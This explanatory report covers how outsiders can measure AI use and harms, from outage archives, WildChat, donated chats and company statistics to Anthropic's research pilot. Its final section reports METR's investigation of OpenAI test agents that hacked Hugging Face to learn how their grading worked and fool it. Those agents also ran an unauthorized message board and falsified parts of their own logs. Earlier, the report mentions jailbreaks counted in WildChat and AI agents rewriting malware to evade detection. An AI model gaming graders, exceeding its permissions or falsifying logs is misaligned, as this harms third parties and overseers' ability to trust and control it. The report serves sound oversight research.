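Half of ChatGPT's incidents took longer than 79 minutes to resolve, compared with 56 minutes for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Claude's incidents came closer together, but it had no outages on 93% of days, compared with 89% for ChatGPT. This is possible because companies don't count every incident as an outage. The two records also start at different times, so these figures don't show which chatbot was more reliable.

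The formula for a day's availability is also rough. If *M* is the number of minutes of major outage and *P* the number of minutes of partial outage, then:

Availability = 1 − (*M* + 0.3*P*) / 1,440

A partial outage of 100 minutes therefore counts as 30 minutes, and availability that day is 97.9%, whether the outage affected 2% of users or 20%. SAIDI also has flaws as an average, but it weights each interruption by the number of customers who lost power. OpenAI cautions on its status page that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

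Information about causes is as scarce here as in outage archives. Only 6% of the reports that Chu and colleagues analyzed included a postmortem. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, used status pages, archived copies, news and other sources to assemble a much larger registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and internet infrastructure providers from January 2025 to October 2026. In it, 95% of the AI companies' status reports gave no root cause. Some reports were also duplicates. The Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly reports in a row for a single outage, which a simple count of reports would treat as 35 failures.

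Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their data depend on what the companies chose to report. Users' complaints offer a partial check. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the analytics company Ookla counted 3.7 million problem reports about AI services on Downdetector's US site between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Ookla defined a bad day as one with more than ten times a service's median number of reports. Four major AI apps had a combined six bad days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude. Some of that rise may reflect user growth. If Ookla used one median for the whole period, a fast-growing service would pass the threshold more easily later on, even if it failed no more often.

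All of these sources show when a service was down, but not what it did while it was running. For example, a chatbot that sent voters to the wrong polling places throughout election day would still be recorded as 100% available.

Wu used outages to study how traders use AI, without access to logs. Ethereum is a public blockchain, so anyone can see when a trader releases a new automated trading program and when existing programs make trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, the number of traders' accounts releasing new programs fell by about a third, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 51%. Programs already running kept trading as usual. Wu concluded that these traders use AI to write their software but not to make trades.

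This is good evidence of reliance on AI, partly because the same accounts' releases of other kinds of programs didn't fall. But the method needs a public record of the work people do with AI, and few activities have one. It also can't show what the traders asked for or whether the code was good.

### Why AI use is hard to see from outside

People outside a utility can observe the effects of a power outage. Streetlights go dark, and home internet connections stop responding, which Bayat and colleagues used to detect outages. A conversation with a chatbot usually has no effects that outsiders can observe. Nicholas gives this as the main reason AI is harder to study than social media, where much of what people do is public.

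Nicholas gives the example of the craze for eating Tide Pods, which are capsules of laundry detergent. Few people would have predicted that social media would encourage children to eat them, but the videos were public, so journalists and researchers could warn people and health officials could respond. If a chatbot gave equally dangerous advice in private conversations, the public would find it much harder to discover.

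Public forum posts are a poor guide to how people use AI. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-2, an early language model, it searched forums for signs that people were using the model to cause harm and found none. That is weak evidence of safety, since someone running a scam has little reason to advertise it. Nicholas adds that forum posts may describe what people hope to do with AI more than what they do with it.

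Intuition is also a poor substitute for logs. Early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before ChatGPT's release, though parents and teachers had expected it to cause a surge.

Outsiders can still learn some things about AI use without logs. Some uses leave traces because they affect other people. For example, a company that has been hacked with the help of AI may find evidence of the attack. Users, like the AI company, often have copies of their private conversations, and most of what independent researchers know about the content of real conversations comes from users who agreed to share theirs.

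### WildChat

The best-known public collection is WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a website that required no account. In exchange, users had to agree twice to let the team collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. It removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details before releasing the conversations.

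The collection provides evidence that no survey could. Zhao and colleagues searched it for seven "jailbreaks", ready-made prompts that people copy from the internet to get around a chatbot's restrictions, and found 9,845 uses. A toxicity detector flagged 71% of the responses to the most effective jailbreak. The average across all seven, weighted by use, was about 52%, lower than the 70% success rate that Nicholas gives for jailbreaks in general.

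The free, anonymous access that made WildChat possible also influenced who used it and for what. Russia and China accounted for a quarter of the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that users may have had low incomes, lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, or wanted to push the model's limits with explicit material. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. A researcher could therefore get rates almost 40 times apart depending on the collection, and the true rate on ChatGPT could differ from both.

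*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later version of WildChat with private logs from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. The table shows the share of conversations on several subjects in each service, counting only people who used it on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
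| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than Copilot's occasional users. Requests for more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of Copilot conversations over six months in 2024, but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat conversations. The WildChat data cover a longer period, which may explain part of the difference, but someone with only this public data could easily have got the direction of Copilot's trend wrong.

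Starting in September 2024, WildChat's daily totals jumped because users, or programs acting for them, were sending huge numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, rather than having conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from that month on.

Copilot is an imperfect benchmark because it was tied to a search engine and the sample covered only its English-language version. The comparison was possible only because Tomlinson works at Microsoft and Hicke was an intern there. Researchers who suspect that a public collection is unrepresentative can't measure by how much without a company's logs.

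### Donated histories

Donated histories avoid one problem with WildChat, whose users knew before they typed anything that researchers would read it. Donors usually wrote their conversations before anyone asked for them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants used their right to a copy of their personal data to download their ChatGPT histories, and received $5 for the conversations plus smaller sums for a survey and other files.

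The resulting dataset contains 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. It covers each person for about two years on average, so the team could study how people's habits changed. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for what to discuss next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. WildChat is much less suited to studying such changes because nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation.

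But Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and just 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users would have qualified. The donors were also 61% male and mostly under 45, and all of them were willing to hand over their chats for a few dollars. Other donated collections are even smaller. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) is based on the chat histories of 36 undergraduates at one US university, who received $10 each.

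Studies disagree on how much donors differ from people who decline. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 Character.AI users donated their chats. Users were more likely to donate if they had used the chatbot for longer, confided more in it, were single or had lower well-being. An unadjusted analysis would probably make users look unhappier than they are, so the researchers corrected for the difference with a statistical model.

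*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference in how often donors and non-donors used ChatGPT, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison included only established users whom the researchers had already selected. Donors and non-donors could also use ChatGPT equally often but for very different things.

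Small samples often miss rare harms. If 0.15% of users show signs of a suicidal crisis in a given week, about two in three random samples of 300 users would include none of them.

Researchers can instead look for people who have already been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses chats obtained from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Such chats can show how a conversation went wrong over weeks or months, but not how common such conversations are.

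### Incidents that reach the news

Journalists referred some of those 19 people to the researchers after investigating their stories. News coverage can lead researchers to records that would otherwise stay private, and reporters can check whether the events described in a chat happened.

News reporting is the main source for public lists of AI harms. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, largely from news articles. Such lists are useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had anticipated and for showing that a harm has happened at least once.

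News reports are not very useful for measuring how common an AI harm is. A case usually becomes news only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and tells a reporter, and an editor finds it interesting. A wrongful death lawsuit may attract dozens of articles, while a thousand people who each got slightly bad medical advice may attract none. If the number of reported cases doubles in a year, the systems may have become more dangerous, or they may have gained users or drawn more attention from reporters.

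The federal DOE-417 reports have a similar bias towards large events, but their threshold of 50,000 customers is public and fixed. Nobody can state the threshold for newspaper coverage, so researchers can't correct for it.

### Percentages from OpenAI

Only the companies can measure rare harms across all their users, and they sometimes publish the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress:

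| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures are hard to interpret, but they were a real improvement on having none. No collection of volunteers' chats could have produced them, and 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

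In the row on suicide, the share of users and the share of messages use different definitions. The share of users counts only those whose conversations contain explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how many such messages each person sends. Some users also appear in more than one row, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

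The weekly figure also doesn't show what share of users is affected over a year. That share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week and the total number of users stayed the same. The true share is probably between the two. OpenAI's announcement also didn't state how many weekly users it had, which readers need to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

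OpenAI reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real conversations by 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not give the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and these would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer. OpenAI gave absolute scores on tests, such as a rise from 77% to 91% on conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it chose unusually difficult conversations for these tests, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

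### How false alarms distort a small percentage

OpenAI acknowledged that its detection system flags some conversations by mistake and compared this to testing for a rare disease. It did not publish the error rates, which can matter a great deal when true cases are rare.

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, are in crisis. The company's detector catches 80% of those people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

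- It correctly flags 800 people and misses 200.
- It wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000.
- In total it flags 1,799 people, or about 0.18% of users, and 56% of them are false alarms.

The company would report almost twice the true rate, even though its detector correctly classified 99.9% of the people who were not in crisis.

An outsider could correct the figure if the company published both error rates. If the detector catches a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of other users, and the company flags a share *q* of users overall, then the true share is:

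*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.1799% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%) = 0.1%. The next table applies the formula to a published figure of 0.15%, again assuming the detector catches 80% of true cases.

| False alarm rate | True share of users | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19% | None |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 0.13% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 67% |
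| 0.15% | 0 | All |

So the published figure could be slightly too low, or it could consist entirely of false alarms. OpenAI did not describe any correction for errors, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth. It may have corrected its estimates before publishing them, and nothing suggests that the true figures are near zero.

Errors also make it hard to track changes over time. If the number of people in crisis in the example halved, the flagged share would fall only from 0.18% to 0.14%, because the false alarms would remain. If the company instead halved its false alarm rate, the flagged share would fall to 0.13%, which would look like a larger improvement in users' mental health even though the number of people in crisis had not changed.

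OpenAI warned that its estimates could "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. A company can make them comparable by running the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results.

Even the choice between two reasonable detectors can matter. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors on WildChat. At least one flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the team checked messages that only one detector flagged, most were toxic, so counting only the messages that both flagged would have missed many toxic messages. Anyone who disagrees with the team's definition can recount because WildChat is public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can recount its crisis figures.

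### Reports of misuse

Companies also describe individual cases in which people used their systems to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

The cases are much more detailed than OpenAI's percentages. In one, a Russian-speaking spy targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the spy's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote and retried them until they went undetected. Defenders can learn from this that blocking a known program delays attackers less than it used to.

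But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common hacking with Claude is or whether it is rising. Anthropic says that AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it describes. Readers could easily mistake this for a statistic about hackers in general, but Anthropic would be more likely to pick operations that rely heavily on AI for a report on novel misuse.

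Anthropic says that none of the cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic points to those models' safeguards against hacking, which may well be the reason. But fewer attackers may have had access to them, or misuse may have gone undetected. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know how much people used each model and how much misuse the company's checks miss.

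Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of a case because hacking leaves evidence with the victims. The spy also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic, and Microsoft had published its own account of that technique in July 2026. A person who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot may have only the conversation to show an investigator.

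## Outside studies run through a company's own system

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams ask their own questions about its users' conversations without giving them the conversations to read. The teams came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot. For each team, Claude read roughly 250,000 conversations and answered the team's questions about each. The team then received descriptions and counts.

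Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies that outsiders had run on an AI company's own usage data. Hicke and Tomlinson had also used private logs, but from inside Microsoft.

### One question from start to finish

The pilot used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, a tool that Anthropic's staff built for their own research. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, report the Stanford study and print the exact wording of its questions. One of them asked how much was at stake in the task a user brought to Claude. It went through these steps:

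1. The Stanford team wrote the question. It told Claude to consider how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm a mistake would do. Claude then had to pick one of five labels: "ephemeral" (such as personal notes), "operational" (a draft presentation for colleagues), "consequential" (a client email that needs careful wording), "high stakes" (a contract with legal liability) or "not applicable" (casual chat, or a question with nothing to produce).
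2. The team tested the question on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could read the text and see whether Claude's labels made sense.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final version.
4. Claude applied it to 249,834 conversations, drawn at random from those between April 25 and May 9, 2026. For each one, it wrote a sentence on each of the three considerations before choosing a label.
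5. Software counted the labels.

Open-ended questions need more processing. The Stanford team also asked Claude to describe each high-stakes task in one sentence, which it did for 19,447 conversations. Software grouped similar sentences, and Claude wrote a name and description for each group. The software dropped or merged any group below a minimum number of conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff then read every remaining description and redacted or removed some before sending the results to Stanford. Stanford also received tables showing how the answers to different questions overlapped, so it could check, for example, whether conversations with more at stake were longer.

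Among the conversations with a task to assess, Claude labeled 20% ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high stakes. The last two add up to 56%, and Anthropic told readers that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. But 34% of conversations had no task to assess, so consequential and high-stakes tasks made up about 37% of all conversations.

The "consequential" label also covers more ordinary work than its name suggests, such as a carefully worded client email. If a fifth of the tasks with that label were really operational, the consequential share would fall from 56% to 47%, no longer a majority.

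The scores for health advice show how much the results depend on the question's wording. Shao and colleagues gave each subject an average score, from 0 if every task was ephemeral to 3 if every task was high stakes. Legal and financial guidance scored 2.14, software development 1.37, and personal health and lifestyle guidance only 1.19. All the examples of high-stakes tasks in the question come from the workplace, and pure questions and answers count as "not applicable". A request to check whether two medicines are safe to take together could therefore be left out of the results. This is reasonable for a study of work, but the low score doesn't show that people rarely bring Claude serious health questions.

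### What the three teams found

Stanford mainly studied how much control people keep when they work with AI. In 72% of conversations the user led and Claude assisted, while in 18% Claude did most or all of the work. That share was 59% for making slide decks and 5% for personal medical guidance.

About half of all conversations contained friction, the team's term for anything that slowed the user down. The user alone caused 19% of it, usually by giving too little detail, and the model alone caused 39%. In the other 42%, a vague request led to a misunderstanding that made the problem worse. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction led to something useful 82% of the time.

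The most worrying result is that users substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones. They also asked for explanations more often in high-stakes conversations (21%, compared with 11%). In their results, Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that users examine the output most closely when the stakes are highest, but in their conclusion they warn that human oversight may be weakening there. Reading some of the conversations might show which interpretation is right, but the team could not do that.

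The paper also states that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations, excluding the 30% in which the user was not trying to learn anything. That is 117,544 conversations, or 47% of the total.

Oxford and METR were still writing up their studies when Anthropic announced the pilot in August 2026, so their results are preliminary. The Oxford team is studying how people feel while using Claude. Users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and to push back where it refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged where it was eccentric. The team also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to each other much as they were in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

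These links don't show that Claude's manner changed anyone's mood, since a cheerful user may also bring out a warmer reply. Part of the pattern could come from the measurement, because Claude rated both the user's feelings and its own behavior from the same text. Anthropic had tested the tool's accuracy on conversation topics, but not on judgments like these.

METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an earlier study, defined the measure:

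Time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

A job that would take a programmer three hours alone and takes one hour with Claude has a factor of 3. In the pilot, Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared these estimates with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. The sample covers the weeks before and after a new model's release. So far, newer models appear to save significantly more time, but Anthropic's summary gives no figures.

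METR also compared Claude's guesses with the known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. That is encouraging, but a correlation can't rule out a consistent error. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and every time savings factor would be twice as high as it should be. A comparison between two models would still be sound, because factors of 6 and 4 have the same ratio as factors of 3 and 2. The comparison would become unreliable if people gave the newer model different kinds of work and Claude misjudged those by a different amount.

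METR's proposal was similar to Anthropic's own research on coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. An outside team working on similar data could be a valuable check on such findings. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists and thought this improved both teams' work, but it also made METR's study a little less independent.

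### Who decided what

Anthropic chose the partners. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company wanted groups with expertise it lacked, and it already knew and trusted all three. Anthropic paid for all the runs on Claude data and, where necessary, for the tests on WildChat. The Stanford group also had a grant from the university.

The teams chose their research questions and designed their studies. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions for the tool and checked for legal risks, but Anthropic says its staff did not steer the studies towards flattering results. The teams then had about 60 days to analyze the data and share a draft.

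The agreements let Anthropic review the research on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise, the teams could publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for the company. Accuracy may be the broadest of these grounds, but Anthropic reports using it only to request corrections to descriptions of how its tool works.

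Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, the research group that ran the pilot, had the last word on what data to share. It withheld or edited a small part of the answers to open-ended questions:

| Team | Source of conversations | Groups withheld or edited | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 3.0% |

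Oxford's figures don't include one question that Anthropic removed entirely. In each case, the company told the researchers which groups it had changed and why.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic withheld from Stanford. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, which made up fewer than 5% of the total. Anthropic says that it shared most descriptions of misuse and redacted only those that explained how users got around its safeguards. If Stanford's account is right, its results describe only people who follow the rules. However, at least some rule-testing remained in the data, since one group that Stanford received consists of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals.

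Either way, the pilot is poorly suited to studying which jailbreaks defeat Claude's safeguards. Zhao and colleagues could count jailbreaks in WildChat because they had the text of the conversations.

The three teams were largely independent in that they could publish unwelcome findings without Anthropic's approval, but they needed its approval to get any data. Researchers who hope to be invited to the next round may prefer not to embarrass the company, whatever their contract allows, and outsiders can't tell whether this affected which questions the teams asked.

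### When nobody can read the conversations

A badly worded question can produce neat categories that misrepresent what people said. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude for every user's attitude to running. Claude has to answer even when a conversation has nothing to do with running, so it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers sitting still and therefore dislikes running. Asking what Claude did wrong in each conversation, without allowing "nothing" as an answer, will likewise produce reports of faults where there were none.

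The Oxford question that Anthropic removed may have had a problem like this. Staff strongly suspected that its wording had led Claude to write misleading descriptions. They noticed the problem when they reviewed the output, but they could easily have missed a less obvious mistake.

The tool also tends to make conversations sound worse than they are. Its instructions slightly favor groups that clearly describe harmful behavior, so Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". This helps Anthropic's staff find real harms, but it would be misleading in a study of how common they are. Anthropic strongly advises against using the open-ended groups for that purpose and recommends questions with fixed answers instead.

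Even the size of an open-ended group is partly arbitrary, because running the tool twice on the same conversations produces different groups. The tool also puts each conversation into only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. In Anthropic's original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match the description of their group.

Anthropic's own researchers deal with these problems by revising their questions over several weeks. Outside teams could not do this with Claude data, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They had to test their questions on WildChat instead. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, which are less casual and less creative.

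Stanford's tests show how limited this preparation was. For each question, the team labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared its labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. At first they agreed 56% of the time. The team then reworded its questions until the labels matched on every conversation. But a model that is right only 74% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in 20 attempts, and adjusting the wording to fit those same ten conversations made a perfect score more likely.

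The team next tried its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. If *p*ᵢ is the share of conversations with label *i* and there are *K* labels, the score is:

*H* = −Σ(*p*ᵢ × log *p*ᵢ) / log *K*

The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75, which the team considered good. This test can expose a question that always gets the same answer, but not one that gets wrong answers, since labels assigned at random would score close to 1. Applying the formula to the published results for Claude gives about 0.92, so the labels were spread much more evenly than on WildChat, and the question was applied to a different mix of tasks from the one the team had tested it on.

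Stanford had one sign that Claude was consistent. Claude classified the task as high-stakes in 12% of the conversations that had a task to assess, or 7.9% of all conversations. On a separate yes-or-no question about high stakes, it answered yes for 7.8%. However, because Claude answered both questions, a misreading of "high stakes" could have affected both results equally.

### Whose conversations were missing

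The pilot used only conversations from people with free or paid personal accounts. It included no data from Anthropic's business customers or from developers who build on its models through its programming interface (API). The Claude Code sample was further limited to users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

These exclusions especially limit Stanford's study because it is about work. The study includes a freelancer who drafts contracts on a personal account but not an employee who does so through an employer's account. The sample also left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in which Claude works as an agent, so the finding that users usually stay in charge may not apply to those products. The results cover only one company's users over about two weeks.

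Each team got its own random sample and couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next. The teams therefore can't tell whether someone becomes more dependent on Claude over months. Researchers can study that question with donated chat histories.

Rare harms may also be missing from the results. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 should appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000. If those examples are too few to form a group, the software will drop them or merge them into another group. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially after an outside privacy audit, so future studies may miss more of these cases.

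### How this differs from an outage archive

Dunn and colleagues chose their own questions and kept the raw observations, so they could decide how to group snapshots into interruptions after collecting the data, and try another grouping if one looked wrong. The pilot's teams had to choose their questions before they saw any Claude data. If Stanford now wanted to ask a better question about health advice, it would have to ask Anthropic for another run.

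Anthropic has published the data each team received, so anyone can check the researchers' calculations. But nobody outside the company can check whether Claude labeled a particular conversation correctly. Outage archivists had a similar problem with utilities' maps, though they could compare some of their data with other records.

In some ways the Anthropic teams were better off than someone copying an outage map, who gets only the fields the utility posts. Those fields often leave out the cause. The Stanford team could ask about anything in the text, and it studied a random sample of real conversations from personal accounts.

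Access is also much less certain than it was for the archivists. The archivists needed no invitation and could keep collecting for years, as long as the map stayed online. Anthropic found its pilot slow and expensive to run. It has invited interested researchers to fill out a form but has not promised to repeat the pilot on a larger scale.

### Programs at other companies

OpenAI has the most similar program, the Economic Research Exchange. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved product and usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. It ruled out sharing conversations under any circumstances. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first group, from universities including Chicago, Columbia and Yale.

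The researchers do the analysis themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's staff, which could give them more freedom to explore the data than Anthropic's partners had. OpenAI's application form asks whether applicants need data from ChatGPT, the API or the coding agent Codex, so projects might also cover business use, though applicants may not get the data they request.

OpenAI has more influence over what researchers study and how they publish it. It judges proposals partly by how well they match its economics team's priorities, so a study of how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis would probably not qualify. Researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but they must share interim findings and coordinate publication through an OpenAI review. The company says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is vague enough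 to cause disagreements over an unflattering result, and the request for proposals contains no explicit promise like Anthropic's that researchers may publish inconvenient findings.

Researchers outside the program can use OpenAI Signals, a set of regularly updated statistics. It breaks down ChatGPT use by country, age group and purpose, with a small amount of random noise added to protect privacy (OpenAI, 2026). Like SAIFI and SAIDI, these statistics are public and useful for following broad trends, but the company decides what to measure. The first release covered only consumer accounts and excluded people who had opted out of having their data used for training.

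Microsoft has published research on its own logs, including *It's About Time* (2025), which used summaries of 37.5 million Copilot conversations. It also funds outside scholars through its *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*, but the funding does not necessarily include access to usage data. Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have a public program that lets outside teams use its chatbot logs to study their own questions, although either company may have private arrangements with some researchers.

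## Who sees the records of AI incidents

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skill, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. At the end of that month, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw and is probably the fullest public account of outsiders working from an AI company's incident record.

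Two of the three worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The agents were in an internal test, so the records contained no customer conversations, and OpenAI's limits on the investigation had little to do with user privacy. When METR gives OpenAI's reason for cutting something, it is usually intellectual property.

### What METR received

OpenAI supplied a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning. The team sorted the board's 1.2 million raw entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the transcripts were extremely long.

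The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. For the first two visits, it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in a draft that this left gaps. OpenAI then invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The team already had some of these.

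The larger set corrected at least one misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly in the messages, and METR had thought it referred to a stage of some project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the other agents' work.

To see how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the log of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had logs for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but many logs had small gaps, so it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Dunn and colleagues made a similar check by comparing their outage archive with federal reports. Both checks share a weakness, because in each one the two records being compared came from the company under study. METR's sample was also fairly small. Even if it had traced all 100 messages, as many as 3% of all messages on the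 board could still have come from agents whose logs it lacked.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the data. It spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each additional dataset.

### What the records added

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes OpenAI's first account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic grading worked so that they could fool it. A company that only hid its answer keys better would therefore not remove the main reason for the break-in.

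METR could also count the agents that used the message board (about 1,200) and those that joined the attack (about 700). Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, which METR thought had pushed them to look for ways to cheat. They also believed that a grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI ran no such check. Hugging Face's own records of the attack could hardly have shown what the agents believed about their grading.

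OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and METR's was 91. OpenAI's covered a longer period, including the days after the attack, and in it the company disclosed that it had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its report, so the two aren't fully separate accounts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking it.

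### What METR could not check

The agreement limited METR to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior.

The agreement excluded questions that a regulator would probably ask first: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded how training had produced the behavior and whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but METR could not investigate either activity.

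The team also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and describes it as an internal research prototype never intended for release. Without the model, researchers can read a transcript of what an agent did, but they can't test whether it would do the same under different instructions.

There was also some doubt about the accuracy of the logs. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Outage records can also be wrong, because an engineer made a mistake or a utility wanted to look good, but a broken power line can't alter them as an AI agent might alter its logs. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI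 agents' behavior as carefully as critical security systems.

Three people could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was awkward because the same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the team did not notice for some time. These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described a plainly malicious act without making the malice clear. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

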